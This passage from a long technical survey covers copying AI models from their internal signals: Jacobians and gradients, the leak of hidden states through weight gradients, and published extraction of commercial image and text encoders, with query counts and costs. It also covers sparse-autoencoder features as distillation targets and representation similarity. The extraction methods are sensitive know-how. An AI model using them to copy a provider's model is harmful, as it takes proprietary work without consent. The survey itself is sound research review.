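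A large model's Jacobian is also too big to return. For the Gemma teacher described earlier, there are 82 million derivatives of one position's 32,000 logits with respect to one token's 2,560 starting values. Each position in a 2,048-token passage depends on its own token and all the earlier ones, so the whole Jacobian has about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ numbers. That is almost a million times as many as in the passage's hidden states across all layers.

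A provider would therefore return selected gradients. One backward pass gives the derivatives of a single number, such as one logit or a weighted sum of logits, with respect to the whole passage. This takes about as much arithmetic as running the model forward. Covering all 32,000 logits at one position would take one backward pass for each. Someone who knew the output matrix would need only 2,560 passes, because the logits are all computed from 2,560 hidden values.

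Using random directions reduces this computation, as in the Atari experiment, but each pass then tests only one direction. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) used ten directions to compare the Jacobians of an image generator and its distilled version. The comparison took about three hours, with 100 prompts and one backward pass per model for each direction. The similarity of the outputs did not predict the similarity of the Jacobians, so a student can imitate a teacher's answers well without learning how those answers respond to small changes.

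Training on gradients also requires much more computation for the student. An ordinary training step takes about six operations per weight for each token. To match gradients, the student must first calculate its own gradient and then differentiate that calculation with respect to its weights, which roughly doubles the count to 12. By comparison, matching one hidden state added about 3% for Guigon and colleagues' small student. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) avoids calculating the gradients directly, but its method is for image classifiers.

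There is little research from 2025 or 2026 on matching gradients in language models. The most relevant experiment is by Cai and colleagues, who tested the noisy-input approach and blending neighbouring tokens. During the first half of training, they added small random amounts of eight other tokens to each input token, and the student learned the teacher's predictions for these altered inputs. The 135-million-parameter student's log-perplexity fell by 0.015 on average.

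However, the students did not learn the teacher's Jacobian. When Cai and colleagues changed the input slightly, the correlation between the changes in the two models' predictions was at most about 0.03. Giving the teacher and student different noise worked just as well as giving them the same noise, although independent noise removes the term that makes their gradients agree. Altering only the teacher's input still produced about 90% of the gain. Cai and colleagues suggest that noisy targets stop the student from fitting unstable details of the teacher's predictions.

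Some methods described as gradient matching need no access to the network's internals. *CLIP-KD* (2023) distils a model that turns pictures and captions into embeddings, and matches the gradients of its training loss with respect to those embeddings. Anyone who has the embeddings can calculate these gradients.

Gradients with respect to the weights, which some auditors also want, raise a different problem because they can reveal hidden states. For the loss on a single token, the gradient for the output matrix W is

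∂L/∂W = (p − y) hᵀ

For a single token, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the output weight matrix is (p − y)hᵀ, where p holds the model's probabilities, y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and h is the final hidden state. Every row of this gradient is a multiple of h, so one nonzero row reveals h up to a scale factor. If the provider also returns the probabilities, the copier can calculate h exactly. Summing the gradients over many tokens mixes their hidden states and makes them harder to separate.

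## Copying encoders through embedding services

Some companies already sell access to something close to a hidden state. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) names OpenAI, Google and Cohere as providers of embedding services. A customer sends a text or picture and receives an embedding, which they can use to search documents, group similar ones or train a small classifier. An embedding can be computed from a language model's internal vectors. According to *Gemini Embedding* (2025), Google built its encoder from the generative model Gemini. The encoder computes a vector for every token, pools these vectors into one and multiplies the result by a final matrix.

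The provider keeps the encoder's weights secret. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly copied encoders without using their weights, including several commercial ones.

### Fitting a student to embeddings

The copier sends the service a collection of inputs, stores the embeddings and trains a student encoder to reproduce them. The simplest method is regression:

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖tᵢ − r(sᵢ)‖²

Here tᵢ and sᵢ are the teacher's and student's embeddings of input i, N is the number of inputs, and r is a regressor. The copier needs r only if the two embeddings differ in width.

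A contrastive loss also compares different inputs. It pulls the student's embedding of a picture towards the teacher's embedding of the same picture and pushes it away from the embeddings of other pictures. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can't Steal?*, used this version for their method, Cont-Steal:

lossᵢ = −ln [ exp(cos(sᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / (Σₖ exp(cos(sᵢ, tₖ)/τ) + Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(cos(sᵢ, sₖ)/τ)) ]

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and τ is a temperature. Suppose a batch has two pictures and τ = 0.1. The student's embedding of the first picture has a cosine of 0.8 with the teacher's embedding of that picture, and 0.6 with both models' embeddings of the second. The loss is −ln(2,981/3,788) = 0.24. If the two cosines of 0.6 fall to 0.2, the loss drops to 0.005, even though the cosine with the teacher's embedding of the first picture is still 0.8. With embeddings of length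 1, the regression loss for the first picture would be 0.4 in both cases.

### Image encoders

The image encoders in these experiments mostly learned without labels, by giving similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same picture. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, used this to save queries. They trained the student to give the teacher's embedding of the original picture both for that picture and for randomly flipped or recoloured versions:

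loss = (1/N) Σᵢ [‖T(xᵢ) − S(xᵢ)‖ + λ‖T(xᵢ) − S(x̃ᵢ)‖]

T is the teacher, S is the student, x̃ᵢ is an altered version of picture xᵢ, and λ is a weight set to 20. The copier can make a new altered version of each picture in every pass through the data without sending it to the teacher.

Liu and colleagues copied two public encoders and a commercial one from Clarifai. To test an encoder, they trained a small classifier on its embeddings of labelled examples from the test dataset's training set. The table shows percentage accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and on traffic signs.

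| Teacher | Queries | Clothing, teacher | Clothing, student | Signs, teacher | Signs, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ImageNet encoder | 64,058 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 75.3 | 77.0 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 113,000 | 90.4 | 84.8 | 80.5 | 74.5 |
| Clarifai's encoder | 5,000 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 61.0 | 58.2 |

The 5,000 Clarifai queries cost $16. Liu and colleagues spent $931.60 training and testing classifiers on four datasets through the service, enough for about 291,000 queries at the same price. So an ordinary customer could easily send more queries than a copier. The student took 54 hours to train on one graphics processor, while OpenAI used about 256,000 hours of processor time to train CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures.

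These scores make the copies look better than they are, because a student can do fairly well on the tests without a teacher. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues used a teacher trained on CIFAR-10 and gave the copier 2,500 pictures.

| Student's training | Queries | Accuracy on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0 | 71.4% |
| Embeddings of the original pictures only | 2,500 | 51.5% |
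| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 79.2% |
| Embeddings of the altered pictures as well | 252,500 | 79.1% |

The teacher scored 80.7%. The student without a teacher reached 89% of that score, so the embeddings added about eight points. A student trained by plain regression on the same embeddings scored 20 points lower than the one without a teacher. The copier's training method mattered more than access to the embeddings, and querying a hundred times as often did not help.

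Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues tested a copy on harder tasks in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022). Their teacher was trained on 1.2 million unlabelled ImageNet pictures and returned 2,048 numbers for each query. The student also trained on ImageNet pictures, using a contrastive loss except in the row marked "regression". The table gives accuracy in per cent after training a final layer for each task.

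| Queries | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 88.5 | 65.2 | 35.1 |
| 100,000 | 89.0 | 68.1 | 38.9 |
| 200,000 | 90.5 | 79.0 | 53.4 |
| 200,000, regression | 87.6 | 56.1 | 22.6 |
| 250,000 | 90.2 | 80.0 | 57.0 |
| Teacher | 91.9 | 90.3 | 71.5 |

With 200,000 queries, the student came within 1.4 points of the teacher on clothing but was 18 points behind on CIFAR-100. Even 250,000 queries left a gap of more than 14 points on CIFAR-100, although 50,000 would seem almost enough from the clothing results alone. Dziedzic and colleagues do not give a price, but 200,000 queries would have cost $640 at Clarifai's rate.

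Sha and colleagues copied smaller encoders and measured fidelity as well as accuracy. To measure fidelity, they trained one CIFAR-10 classifier on the teacher's embeddings and another on the student's, then counted how often the two agreed. They queried the teacher with either CIFAR-10 pictures, which it had been trained on, or pictures from STL-10, a different collection of object photographs.

| Method | Fidelity, CIFAR-10 queries | Fidelity, STL-10 queries |
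|---|---|---|
| Regression | 78.5% | 49.9% |
| StolenEncoder | 81.1% | 76.6% |
| Dziedzic and colleagues' contrastive loss | 82.6% | 80.6% |
| Cont-Steal | 84.5% | 82.9% |

The choice of method made little difference when the copier had the teacher's training pictures. Without them, the three better methods each scored at least 26 points higher than regression.

Sha and colleagues estimate that copying one of these encoders costs $11.83, compared with $58.68 to train it from scratch. This includes $10 for 10,000 queries at their assumed price. However, Cont-Steal as they describe it sends the teacher a newly altered version of each picture in every pass, so a hundred passes over 10,000 pictures would take a million queries and cost $1,000, far more than training the encoder. A copier could avoid this by reusing stored embeddings, as StolenEncoder does, but the estimate does not show how well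 Cont-Steal would then work.

### Embeddings compared with labels

A company can also use an encoder inside a classifier and return only the predicted class. Sha and colleagues compared copying such a classifier from its labels with copying the encoder from its embeddings by plain regression. With CIFAR-10 pictures as queries, fidelity was 71.2% from labels and 78.5% from embeddings. With pictures of house numbers, it was 19.2% from labels and 50.7% from embeddings. The classifier's ten classes are all animals and vehicles, so the label it assigns to a house number gives little information, while the embedding still contains information about the picture's shapes and colours.

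Part of this gap may come from the test, since the student trained on embeddings also gets a final layer trained on correctly labelled pictures. Dziedzic and colleagues gave both students a newly trained final layer. The teacher was trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three tasks.

| Student learned from | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 66.9 | 56.0 | 38.1 |
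| Embeddings | 75.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| Teacher | 79.0 | 67.9 | 65.1 |

Embeddings beat labels by about nine points on the two object tasks and by 31 points on house numbers, which the classifier's labels did not cover. This is good evidence that an internal representation can transfer abilities that a narrow output does not reveal. Neither comparison reports how many labels a student would need to match the embedding results, so they do not show how many queries embeddings save. Jagielski and colleagues' student, which also learned from pictures never sent to the teacher, would be a stronger baseline than either label-trained student.

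### Text and multimodal encoders

In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied the main text encoders of OpenAI and Cohere. They collected embeddings for 8.7 million search queries and web passages and trained BERT models to match them. The embeddings cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere, and training the larger BERT model, with 340 million parameters, cost about $198. The scores below, out of 100, rate the ten documents an encoder ranks highest for a search.

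| Searches | Cohere | Student | OpenAI | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the student's training data | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 68.8 |
| Other collections | 52.8 | 47.1 | 52.5 | 46.7 |

Both students lost nearly six points on unfamiliar collections. When the copier used Cohere's embeddings for the documents and the student only for the search queries, the score rose to 51.9. The student's embeddings were therefore close enough to the teacher's to work with them, and much of the loss came from using the student's imperfect embeddings for both queries and documents.

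Cohere's model was easier to copy than OpenAI's. On the familiar collection, a smaller student scored 67.5 after training on 100,000 of Cohere's embeddings, while its counterpart scored 64.9 after training on 400,000 of OpenAI's. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's encoder is a version of BERT, because the company publishes a BERT tokenizer for it. This would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that matching hidden states works best between related models. But Cohere's embeddings are also a third as long as OpenAI's, which may make them easier for a small student to match.

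The best loss for images did not work best for text. With 100,000 of Cohere's embeddings, a student trained on cosine distance averaged 52.1 on six tests, while students trained with a contrastive loss averaged 47.1 or 21.2, depending on the temperature. Tamber and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss may push apart texts whose embeddings should be similar, though they tried only two temperatures. The result seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that cosine distance worked much worse than ordinary distance. The findings probably differ because OpenAI and Cohere return embeddings of length 1, which vary only in direction.

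The copies were cheap to make, but a competitor may not have needed them. Tamber and colleagues cite a BERT-base encoder that scored 55.1 on a standard search benchmark, close to Cohere's 55.0 and OpenAI's 55.4.

Developers now use the same method with their own teachers. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) describes a small Google model that learned to match the embeddings of the larger Gemini Embedding model. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) extends this to pictures, sound and video. The 744-million-parameter student started from Gemma 4 and learned by regression to match Gemini Embedding 2's embeddings of each search query, a relevant result and, where available, results that only looked relevant. The teacher's embeddings still work when shortened, so the researchers cut them to the student's 768 numbers and needed no regressor.

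The first training stage relied almost entirely on distillation and used about 300 billion tokens of text, more than 400 times as much as Tamber and colleagues bought embeddings for. In the last stage, on about 600 billion tokens, the developers replaced distillation with contrastive training on the examples themselves. Copying a teacher's embeddings can evidently give a student a good start for very little money, but a developer that wants the best small encoder uses far more data and adds other kinds of training.

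*Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) reports that a small student model learned best from teacher embeddings of 1,024 numbers. It did worse with longer embeddings and slightly worse with embeddings of 768 numbers.

A student can also gain abilities its teacher learned from private data. In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) copied GraphCLIP, which turns part of a network, such as a paper and the papers it cites, into an embedding. GraphCLIP had learned to place this embedding close to the embedding of a written description of that part. To classify a paper, a user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a paper about deep learning" and picks the closest.

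Xu and colleagues trained a student model by regression on GraphCLIP's embeddings, without the descriptions that GraphCLIP had learned from. The student's average accuracy on seven datasets was only 0.15 percentage points lower than GraphCLIP's, and training it took 0.07% as long. The student could classify networks it had never seen because its embeddings still matched the text encoder's. But the copier had unlimited queries, could send the same public networks GraphCLIP had trained on, and had the text encoder, which was public.

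Providers can add noise or watermarks to embeddings to defend against copying, but whether these defences work is contested. *BESA* (2025) presents an attack designed to copy encoders that use them.

### How far the results apply to generative models

An encoder's embedding is its output, so these experiments do not test whether hidden states add anything to a generative model's usual outputs. Embeddings beat labels partly because a label contains so little information, whereas a language model's full logits already reveal its final hidden state. The results are more relevant to a provider that normally returns only text, although a copier can learn a lot from long text answers.

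An embedding service also gives a copier much less to learn from than per-token hidden states would, because it returns a single vector for a whole input. At OpenAI's price of $0.13 per million tokens, the $88 that Tamber and colleagues spent bought about 680 million tokens, or some 74 per text. A service that returned a hidden state for every token would have provided about 74 times as many vectors. Pooling the token vectors into one also discards information. If an encoder averages them, a text with the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) gets the same embedding, (1, 1), as a text with (1, 1) twice.

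However, a copier can use an embedding as it is, whereas a hidden state from the middle of a language model is useful only with the model's later layers. GraphCLIP's student worked immediately because the copier had the matching text encoder. Someone copying a language model would similarly need the teacher's later layers. Without them, the student also has to learn to turn its hidden states into text. *GUIDE* (2025) tried to improve generative students by matching the teacher's final hidden states during pre-training. The added loss made the students worse, even though matching the same kind of vector works well for encoders.

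Tests of encoders are also far easier than the tasks people use frontier models for. Even among encoders, a good average can hide a weakness on harder tasks. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish encoder with 149 million parameters that first learned from a 7.6-billion-parameter teacher and then trained further. It averaged 68.3 on 26 tasks, close to the teacher's 68.7, but scored 59.6 on search tasks to the teacher's 64.5. It made up the difference on easier tasks such as classification. Someone copying a frontier model would mainly want its ability to write, program and reason through many steps, which none of these experiments measured.

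## Sparse autoencoder features as training targets

People can rarely interpret the individual numbers in an embedding or hidden state. A provider could return sparse features instead, which *Position* (2025) recommends because researchers can explain them much more accurately than a network's original neurons. A student can also train on these features, but little research has compared them with hidden states as training targets. There appears to be no published comparison in which a separate student copies a capable language model.

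### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder first turns a hidden state into a long list of feature activations, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the hidden state from that list. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual encoder and decoder:

f = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here h is the hidden state, f holds the activations and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training minimises

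loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × sparsity(f)

where the second term penalises having many active features. Some versions instead keep only the k highest activations.

Suppose h = (3, 5, 2, 1) and the dictionary contains the features below. To keep the example short, each feature has the same weights in the encoder and decoder, and the decoder has no bias.

| Feature | Weights | Weights · h | Bias | Activation | Contribution to ĥ |
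|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 5.8 | −0.8 | 5 | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
| French | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| Quotation | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) | 3.8 | −2.8 | 1 | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| Computer code | (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

The three active features add up to ĥ = (3, 4.6, 2, 0.8). The error is (0, 0.4, 0, 0.2), and its squared length is about 0.5% of the hidden state's.

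Real dictionaries have many more features than the hidden state has numbers. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) trained one with 32,768 features for Pythia-410M, an open model with hidden states of 1,024 numbers. In a middle layer, about 218 features were active for an average token. Training does not name the features, so researchers label each one by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

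### Ways to learn from features

The simplest target is the list of active features. The student gets an extra output layer that assigns each feature a probability pᵢ, and the loss is

loss = −(1/K) Σ ln pᵢ

where the sum covers the K features on the teacher's list. This ignores how active each feature is. A copier who also has the decoder can calculate ĥ and match it through a regressor, as in ordinary hidden-state distillation. To concentrate on one capability, the copier can give the relevant features a larger weight:

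loss = Σ wᵢ (tᵢ − sᵢ)²

Here tᵢ is the teacher's activation of feature i and sᵢ is the student's prediction. In the example above, the teacher's activations are 5, 2, 1 and 0.

| Student's prediction | Active features | Squared error in ĥ | Quotation feature weighted 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 0 | All correct | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 2, 0, 0 | Quotation missing | 1 | 5 |

Matching the reconstruction treats the two mistakes as equally bad. The other two losses penalise the second student more.

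Choosing features as targets could help a small student avoid wasting capacity on unused parts of the hidden state. Features are also compact, and rotating the hidden states and the dictionary together leaves them unchanged. This invariance is only a small advantage, because a linear regressor can learn to undo a rotation, and a student needs a trained output layer to predict features anyway.

The main drawback of training on features is that they lose some of the information in the hidden states. Anyone with the hidden states can train an autoencoder and calculate features, but they can't fully recover the hidden states from those features. *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for an autoencoder trained on the output of Vicuna-7B's last feed-forward network. The autoencoder reproduced more than 99% of the variance on general text, but 94.65% on a set of tasks that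 included Python code, financial text and German. Someone trying to copy a specialised skill could therefore lose more information than the figure for general text suggests.

A feature's label also gives little information about computation. "Legal text" describes when the feature is active, but not how the teacher detects legal text or what its later layers do with that information. Sarkar and Deka trained a student with hidden states of only 128 numbers, and a simple classifier could identify legal text from them with 97.4% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the teacher. But the student's predictions were far from the teacher's.

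### Dictionaries differ between training runs

According to Martin-Linares and Ling, features vary between training runs and with how many features are allowed to be active. A large dictionary may split a feature for punctuation into separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks. A feature for numbers may stop responding to dates once another feature covers them. A student that learned to predict the number feature would then learn "numbers except dates", a distinction that comes from the autoencoder and that the teacher may not use.

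Martin-Linares and Ling looked for features that stay useful when a sparse autoencoder is retrained. They ran seven cycles of training and selection on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with a dictionary of about 65,000 features. After training in each cycle, they scored features by their effect on Gemma's next-token loss and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total score. They copied only the encoder weights of these features into the next autoencoder, froze them and trained everything else from scratch. The last two sets had 197 features in common.

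This doesn't mean that seven independent runs would share 197 features. Copying the encoder weights made it easier for a feature to survive, while the selection considered only the smallest of several nested parts of the dictionary. The 197 features were still useful, since when the researchers replaced them with random directions, the new autoencoder hardly used those directions.

Instability would not matter much to a copier if the provider always used the same dictionary, because the student could learn that one. But if the provider retrained the autoencoder, records from before and after would refer to different features. Instability also makes it harder to pair features from a teacher's dictionary with those from a student's.

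### Students trained on features

The most direct comparison is by Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*. Their teacher was the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, for which a sparse autoencoder was already available. For each token, they scored every feature by multiplying its value by the gradient of GPT-2's next-token loss with respect to that feature. The student learned to predict the features with the highest scores. It then turned its predictions into a vector and inserted it next to the token's hidden state, so that later layers could use both. Once trained, the student runs without GPT-2.

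The students in the table trained on 20 billion tokens. Perplexity is averaged over three collections of text, and accuracy over five tests.

| Student size | Measure | Text only | Text and logits | Text and features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | Perplexity | 61.8 | 58.5 | 58.2 |
| 69 million | Accuracy | 42.7% | 42.8% | 42.9% |
| 386 million | Perplexity | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| 386 million | Accuracy | 46.8% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
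| 1.38 billion | Perplexity | 18.6 | 18.5 | 18.1 |
| 1.38 billion | Accuracy | 48.7% | 49.1% | 49.7% |

Only the first student was smaller than its teacher, and for that student, features and logits worked almost equally well as training targets. Features had a clearer advantage in the larger students, which were stronger than their teacher. In a longer run, the largest student needed 21.5% fewer tokens to match one trained on text alone. Someone copying a model can't conclude much from this reduction, because the teacher was a tenth of the student's size and the comparison did not include logits.

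Tack and colleagues also trained the smallest student to predict GPT-2's whole hidden state instead of the features. They tried three losses, and all of them worked worse than features. Part of the features' advantage came from selecting them by their effect on the loss, which improved sample efficiency by 17.5% over selecting the most active ones. A copier with only the activations could not calculate these effects, because that requires gradients through the rest of the teacher.

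The feature loss alone reduced perplexity only modestly, and the students also benefited from the inserted vector. Inserting a learned vector unrelated to the features took a similar amount of computation but worked less well than inserting the predictions, so the extra computation does not explain the whole gain.

Zhang and colleagues compared features with original activations in larger models, but their aim was to stop the models from forgetting earlier tasks as they learned new ones. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on eight tasks in turn. The teacher was the model as it had been after each earlier task. Matching features gave Vicuna a final average of 53.50%, compared with 51.31% for matching the original activations. For Mistral, the scores were 57.13% and 56.80%. The Mistral difference is probably too small to matter, since they report 57.80% for the same method in another table.

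The two losses also had different forms. The feature loss combined a cosine term with a squared error on the active features, while the activation loss used squared error alone. The cosine term includes values for inactive features, so a copier with only a list of active ones could not use it. Leaving it out might reduce accuracy only slightly. Llama 2 scored 52.57% when trained with the squared error on active features alone and 52.70% with the cosine term added, although it forgot somewhat more without the cosine term. These results don't test copying, because the student started out identical to the teacher and both used the same autoencoder.

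In *Resa*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer reasoning through a sparse autoencoder. They trained it on the activations of a model that had learned to reason better through reinforcement learning. They then inserted it into a second model of the same design and adjusted that model until the insertion changed its predictions as little as possible. After they removed the autoencoder, the second model averaged 47.36% on six tests, up from 41.18% and close to the first model's 48.16%.

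However, the second model reached 48.06% when the autoencoder came from its own activations, so the gain does not seem to depend on copying the better model. When the autoencoder was prepared another way, the better model did help (47.28% versus 44.73%). These differences are hard to interpret because one more correct answer on either of the two 30-question AIME tests raises the average by 0.56 points. The researchers also counted "reasoning features", which respond only to the markers around the model's reasoning, and found none in the layer that produced the best student.

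*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes training a student with mostly zero weights to imitate an ordinary teacher model. Small trained maps convert activations between the two, and the student's own activations serve as the sparse features. During training, the researchers switch from one model to the other partway through a calculation and adjust the student until the result matches the teacher's prediction. Like grafting, this requires running the teacher's layers, so someone who received only features could not do it.

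### Targeting one capability

If a few features accounted for a valuable skill, someone copying a model could ask for only those. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that Gemma-2-9B used when it solved mathematics problems in English but not when it failed the same problems in another language. They then increased these features while the model worked in that language.

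| Features increased | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.23% | 49.20% | 48.23% |
| Selected | 49.20% | 52.41% | 51.77% |
| Random | 47.80% | 46.84% | 52.30% |

The selected features helped in all three languages, but random ones helped slightly more in Vietnamese. Suppressing the selected features in English lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points, compared with 1.4 to 1.8 for random ones. The selected features therefore seem to play some part in solving these problems. But a model can depend on a feature that contains only part of the skill, and Song and colleagues did not train a student on these features.

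In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) trained students to match the parts of a teacher behind one skill, using attention heads instead of sparse features. The teacher was a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. One task was to remember which object was in which box, and earlier research had identified the heads responsible. They paired each relevant student head with a teacher head whose removal reduced accuracy to a similar level, then trained the student to make the paired heads' outputs more similar, as measured by CKA.

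| Training of the 3-billion-parameter student | Boxes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 58% |
| Logits | 78% | 63% |
| Answers and whole attention layers | 79% | 63% |
| Answers and paired heads | 82% | 65% |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 63% | 49% |
| Teacher | 85% | 76% |

The second task was to work out what a character in a story believes. Pairing the right heads raised accuracy by two to four points over training on logits, while pairing heads at random lowered it sharply. The method requires that the relevant heads are already known and that the student can already do the task a little. It also needs each head's output separately, which hidden states and their sparse features don't provide. Wadhwa and colleagues say it is not suited to broad abilities that involve most of the model.

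### Features that output distillation leaves behind

Feature targets would be more clearly useful if students failed to acquire the same features from outputs. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined this with a crosscoder, an autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several models and a separate decoder for each. A 1.5-billion-parameter student learned from the token probabilities of three different teachers. For the two teachers with seven billion parameters, 42 and 30 features respectively had more than half of their total decoder weight in the teacher's decoder. Distillation did not make any of these features shared.

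Instead, the student changed how often it used features it already had. With the third teacher, a feature for the word "Wait" activated 35% less often, almost exactly matching the teacher's usage. In all three cases, more than 98% of the student's frequently used features changed in frequency by less than 20%.

Training on features might therefore transfer something that training on outputs does not. But Yu and colleagues did not test this, and nothing shows that the 42 and 30 features would improve the student. The two models came from the same family, and the student had already been trained on reasoning text. A student less similar to its teacher might gain more from new features, but they might also be harder for it to learn.

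### A minimum width for students

Sarkar and Deka use sparse features to predict how closely a narrow student can match its teacher. A network can represent more features than its hidden state has numbers, because only a few are active at once. If each feature is inactive a fraction α of the time, they estimate that every dimension can hold

g(α) = 1 / [(1 − α) ln(1/(1 − α))]

features. A student of width d keeps the d × g(α) most important ones, and the rest set a floor on its loss:

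L* = Σ Iᵢ E[xᵢ²], summed over the features it drops

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and E[xᵢ²] is its average squared activation. Suppose there are 20 features, each active 10% of the time, with importance 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Then g is 4.34, so a student of width 2 keeps eight features. If the other 12 all have the same average squared activation, it is multiplied by their total importance, 0.88. The formula makes sense only for sparse features, since it gives infinite capacity when every feature is always active.

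Sarkar and Deka tested the formula on 48 configurations of a toy network that compresses 10, 20 or 40 features into at most ten numbers and is trained to recover them. Across 140 comparisons, the predicted and measured floors had a correlation of 0.93. It is less clear how close the predictions were, because the abstract reports a median accuracy above 93%, while the results section gives 93.9% as the mean percentage error. The test also provides little evidence about very sparse features, which matter most in language models. The formula predicts a floor above zero for exactly 140 of the students, and only four of those have features inactive 99% of the time.

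Sarkar and Deka counted 28,665 features in the middle layer of Pythia-410M, which were inactive 99.24% of the time on average. At that sparsity, a layer can hold about 27 features per dimension, so it needs a width of at least 1,065 to hold them all. They then trained five student models on the teacher's outputs.

| Student width | Features kept | Predicted floor | Measured divergence per token |
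|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The two columns have different units, so the researchers fitted a line: measured divergence = 8.97 × predicted floor + 0.623. The line explains 99.3% of the variation, but it has two adjustable numbers and was fitted to only five points. A curve that uses no feature measurements, 11.6/d^0.47 + 0.13, explains 99.8% with three adjustable numbers. This curve also predicts that students would keep improving beyond a width of 1,065.

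The constant of about 0.6 is the larger problem. A student as wide as its teacher should have almost no floor, yet it remained 0.586 away. Sarkar and Deka attribute this to the architecture. Short training could also explain part of it, because each student saw only 492 million tokens (30,000 × 32 × 512), and the narrowest kept improving when they trained it for another 10,000 steps.

If the theory is right, a student that is too narrow cannot fully match its teacher, whether it learns from text, logits, hidden states or features. A copier with enough computing power could avoid this limit by training a student as wide as the teacher.

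## How alike models' representations are, and what matching them costs

A student that is wide enough for all its teacher's features may still arrange them differently. If two models already represent text in similar ways, a simple map can turn one model's hidden states into the other's, and matching them takes little training. But a student would learn little more from matching hidden states it can already reproduce. How much a copier could gain therefore depends partly on how similar the representations of independently trained models are.

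### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become larger and more capable. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and texts are like these shadows, and models trained on either should come to represent the reality behind both. Huh and colleagues expect this because few representations work well for many tasks at once, and larger models are more likely to find them. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which leaves less room for differences.

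They measure similarity by comparing nearest neighbours. Both models process the same n inputs, and each input has a set of k nearest neighbours in each model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

CKA, which Dasgupta and Cohn used as a training loss, compares the whole arrangement instead. Suppose two models each represent six texts, using one number per text.

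| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cats, first | 0 | 0 |
| Cats, second | 1 | 1 |
| Tax, first | 10 | 20 |
| Tax, second | 11 | 21 |
| Football, first | 20 | 10 |
| Football, second | 21 | 11 |

In both models, each text's nearest neighbour is the other text on the same subject, so with k = 1 the overlap is 1. CKA is only 0.25, because the tax and football texts have swapped positions between the two models.

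Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models, giving pictures to the vision models and the pictures' captions to the language models. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest overlap was 0.16. This means that, across 1,024 picture-caption pairs, the two models shared an average of 1.6 out of ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.1, so the agreement is real, but most of the neighbours still differed.

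### Evidence since 2024

A model's width and depth can both inflate these scores. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that the CKA of two unrelated sets of vectors grows roughly with their width divided by the number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs and random vectors of 100 numbers each, it is about 0.09. Researchers also tend to compare every pair of layers and report the highest score, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs.

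To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs many times and recorded the scores for these false pairings. If τ is a score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

With τ = 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. The correction lowered the correlation between language-vision CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between those inputs.

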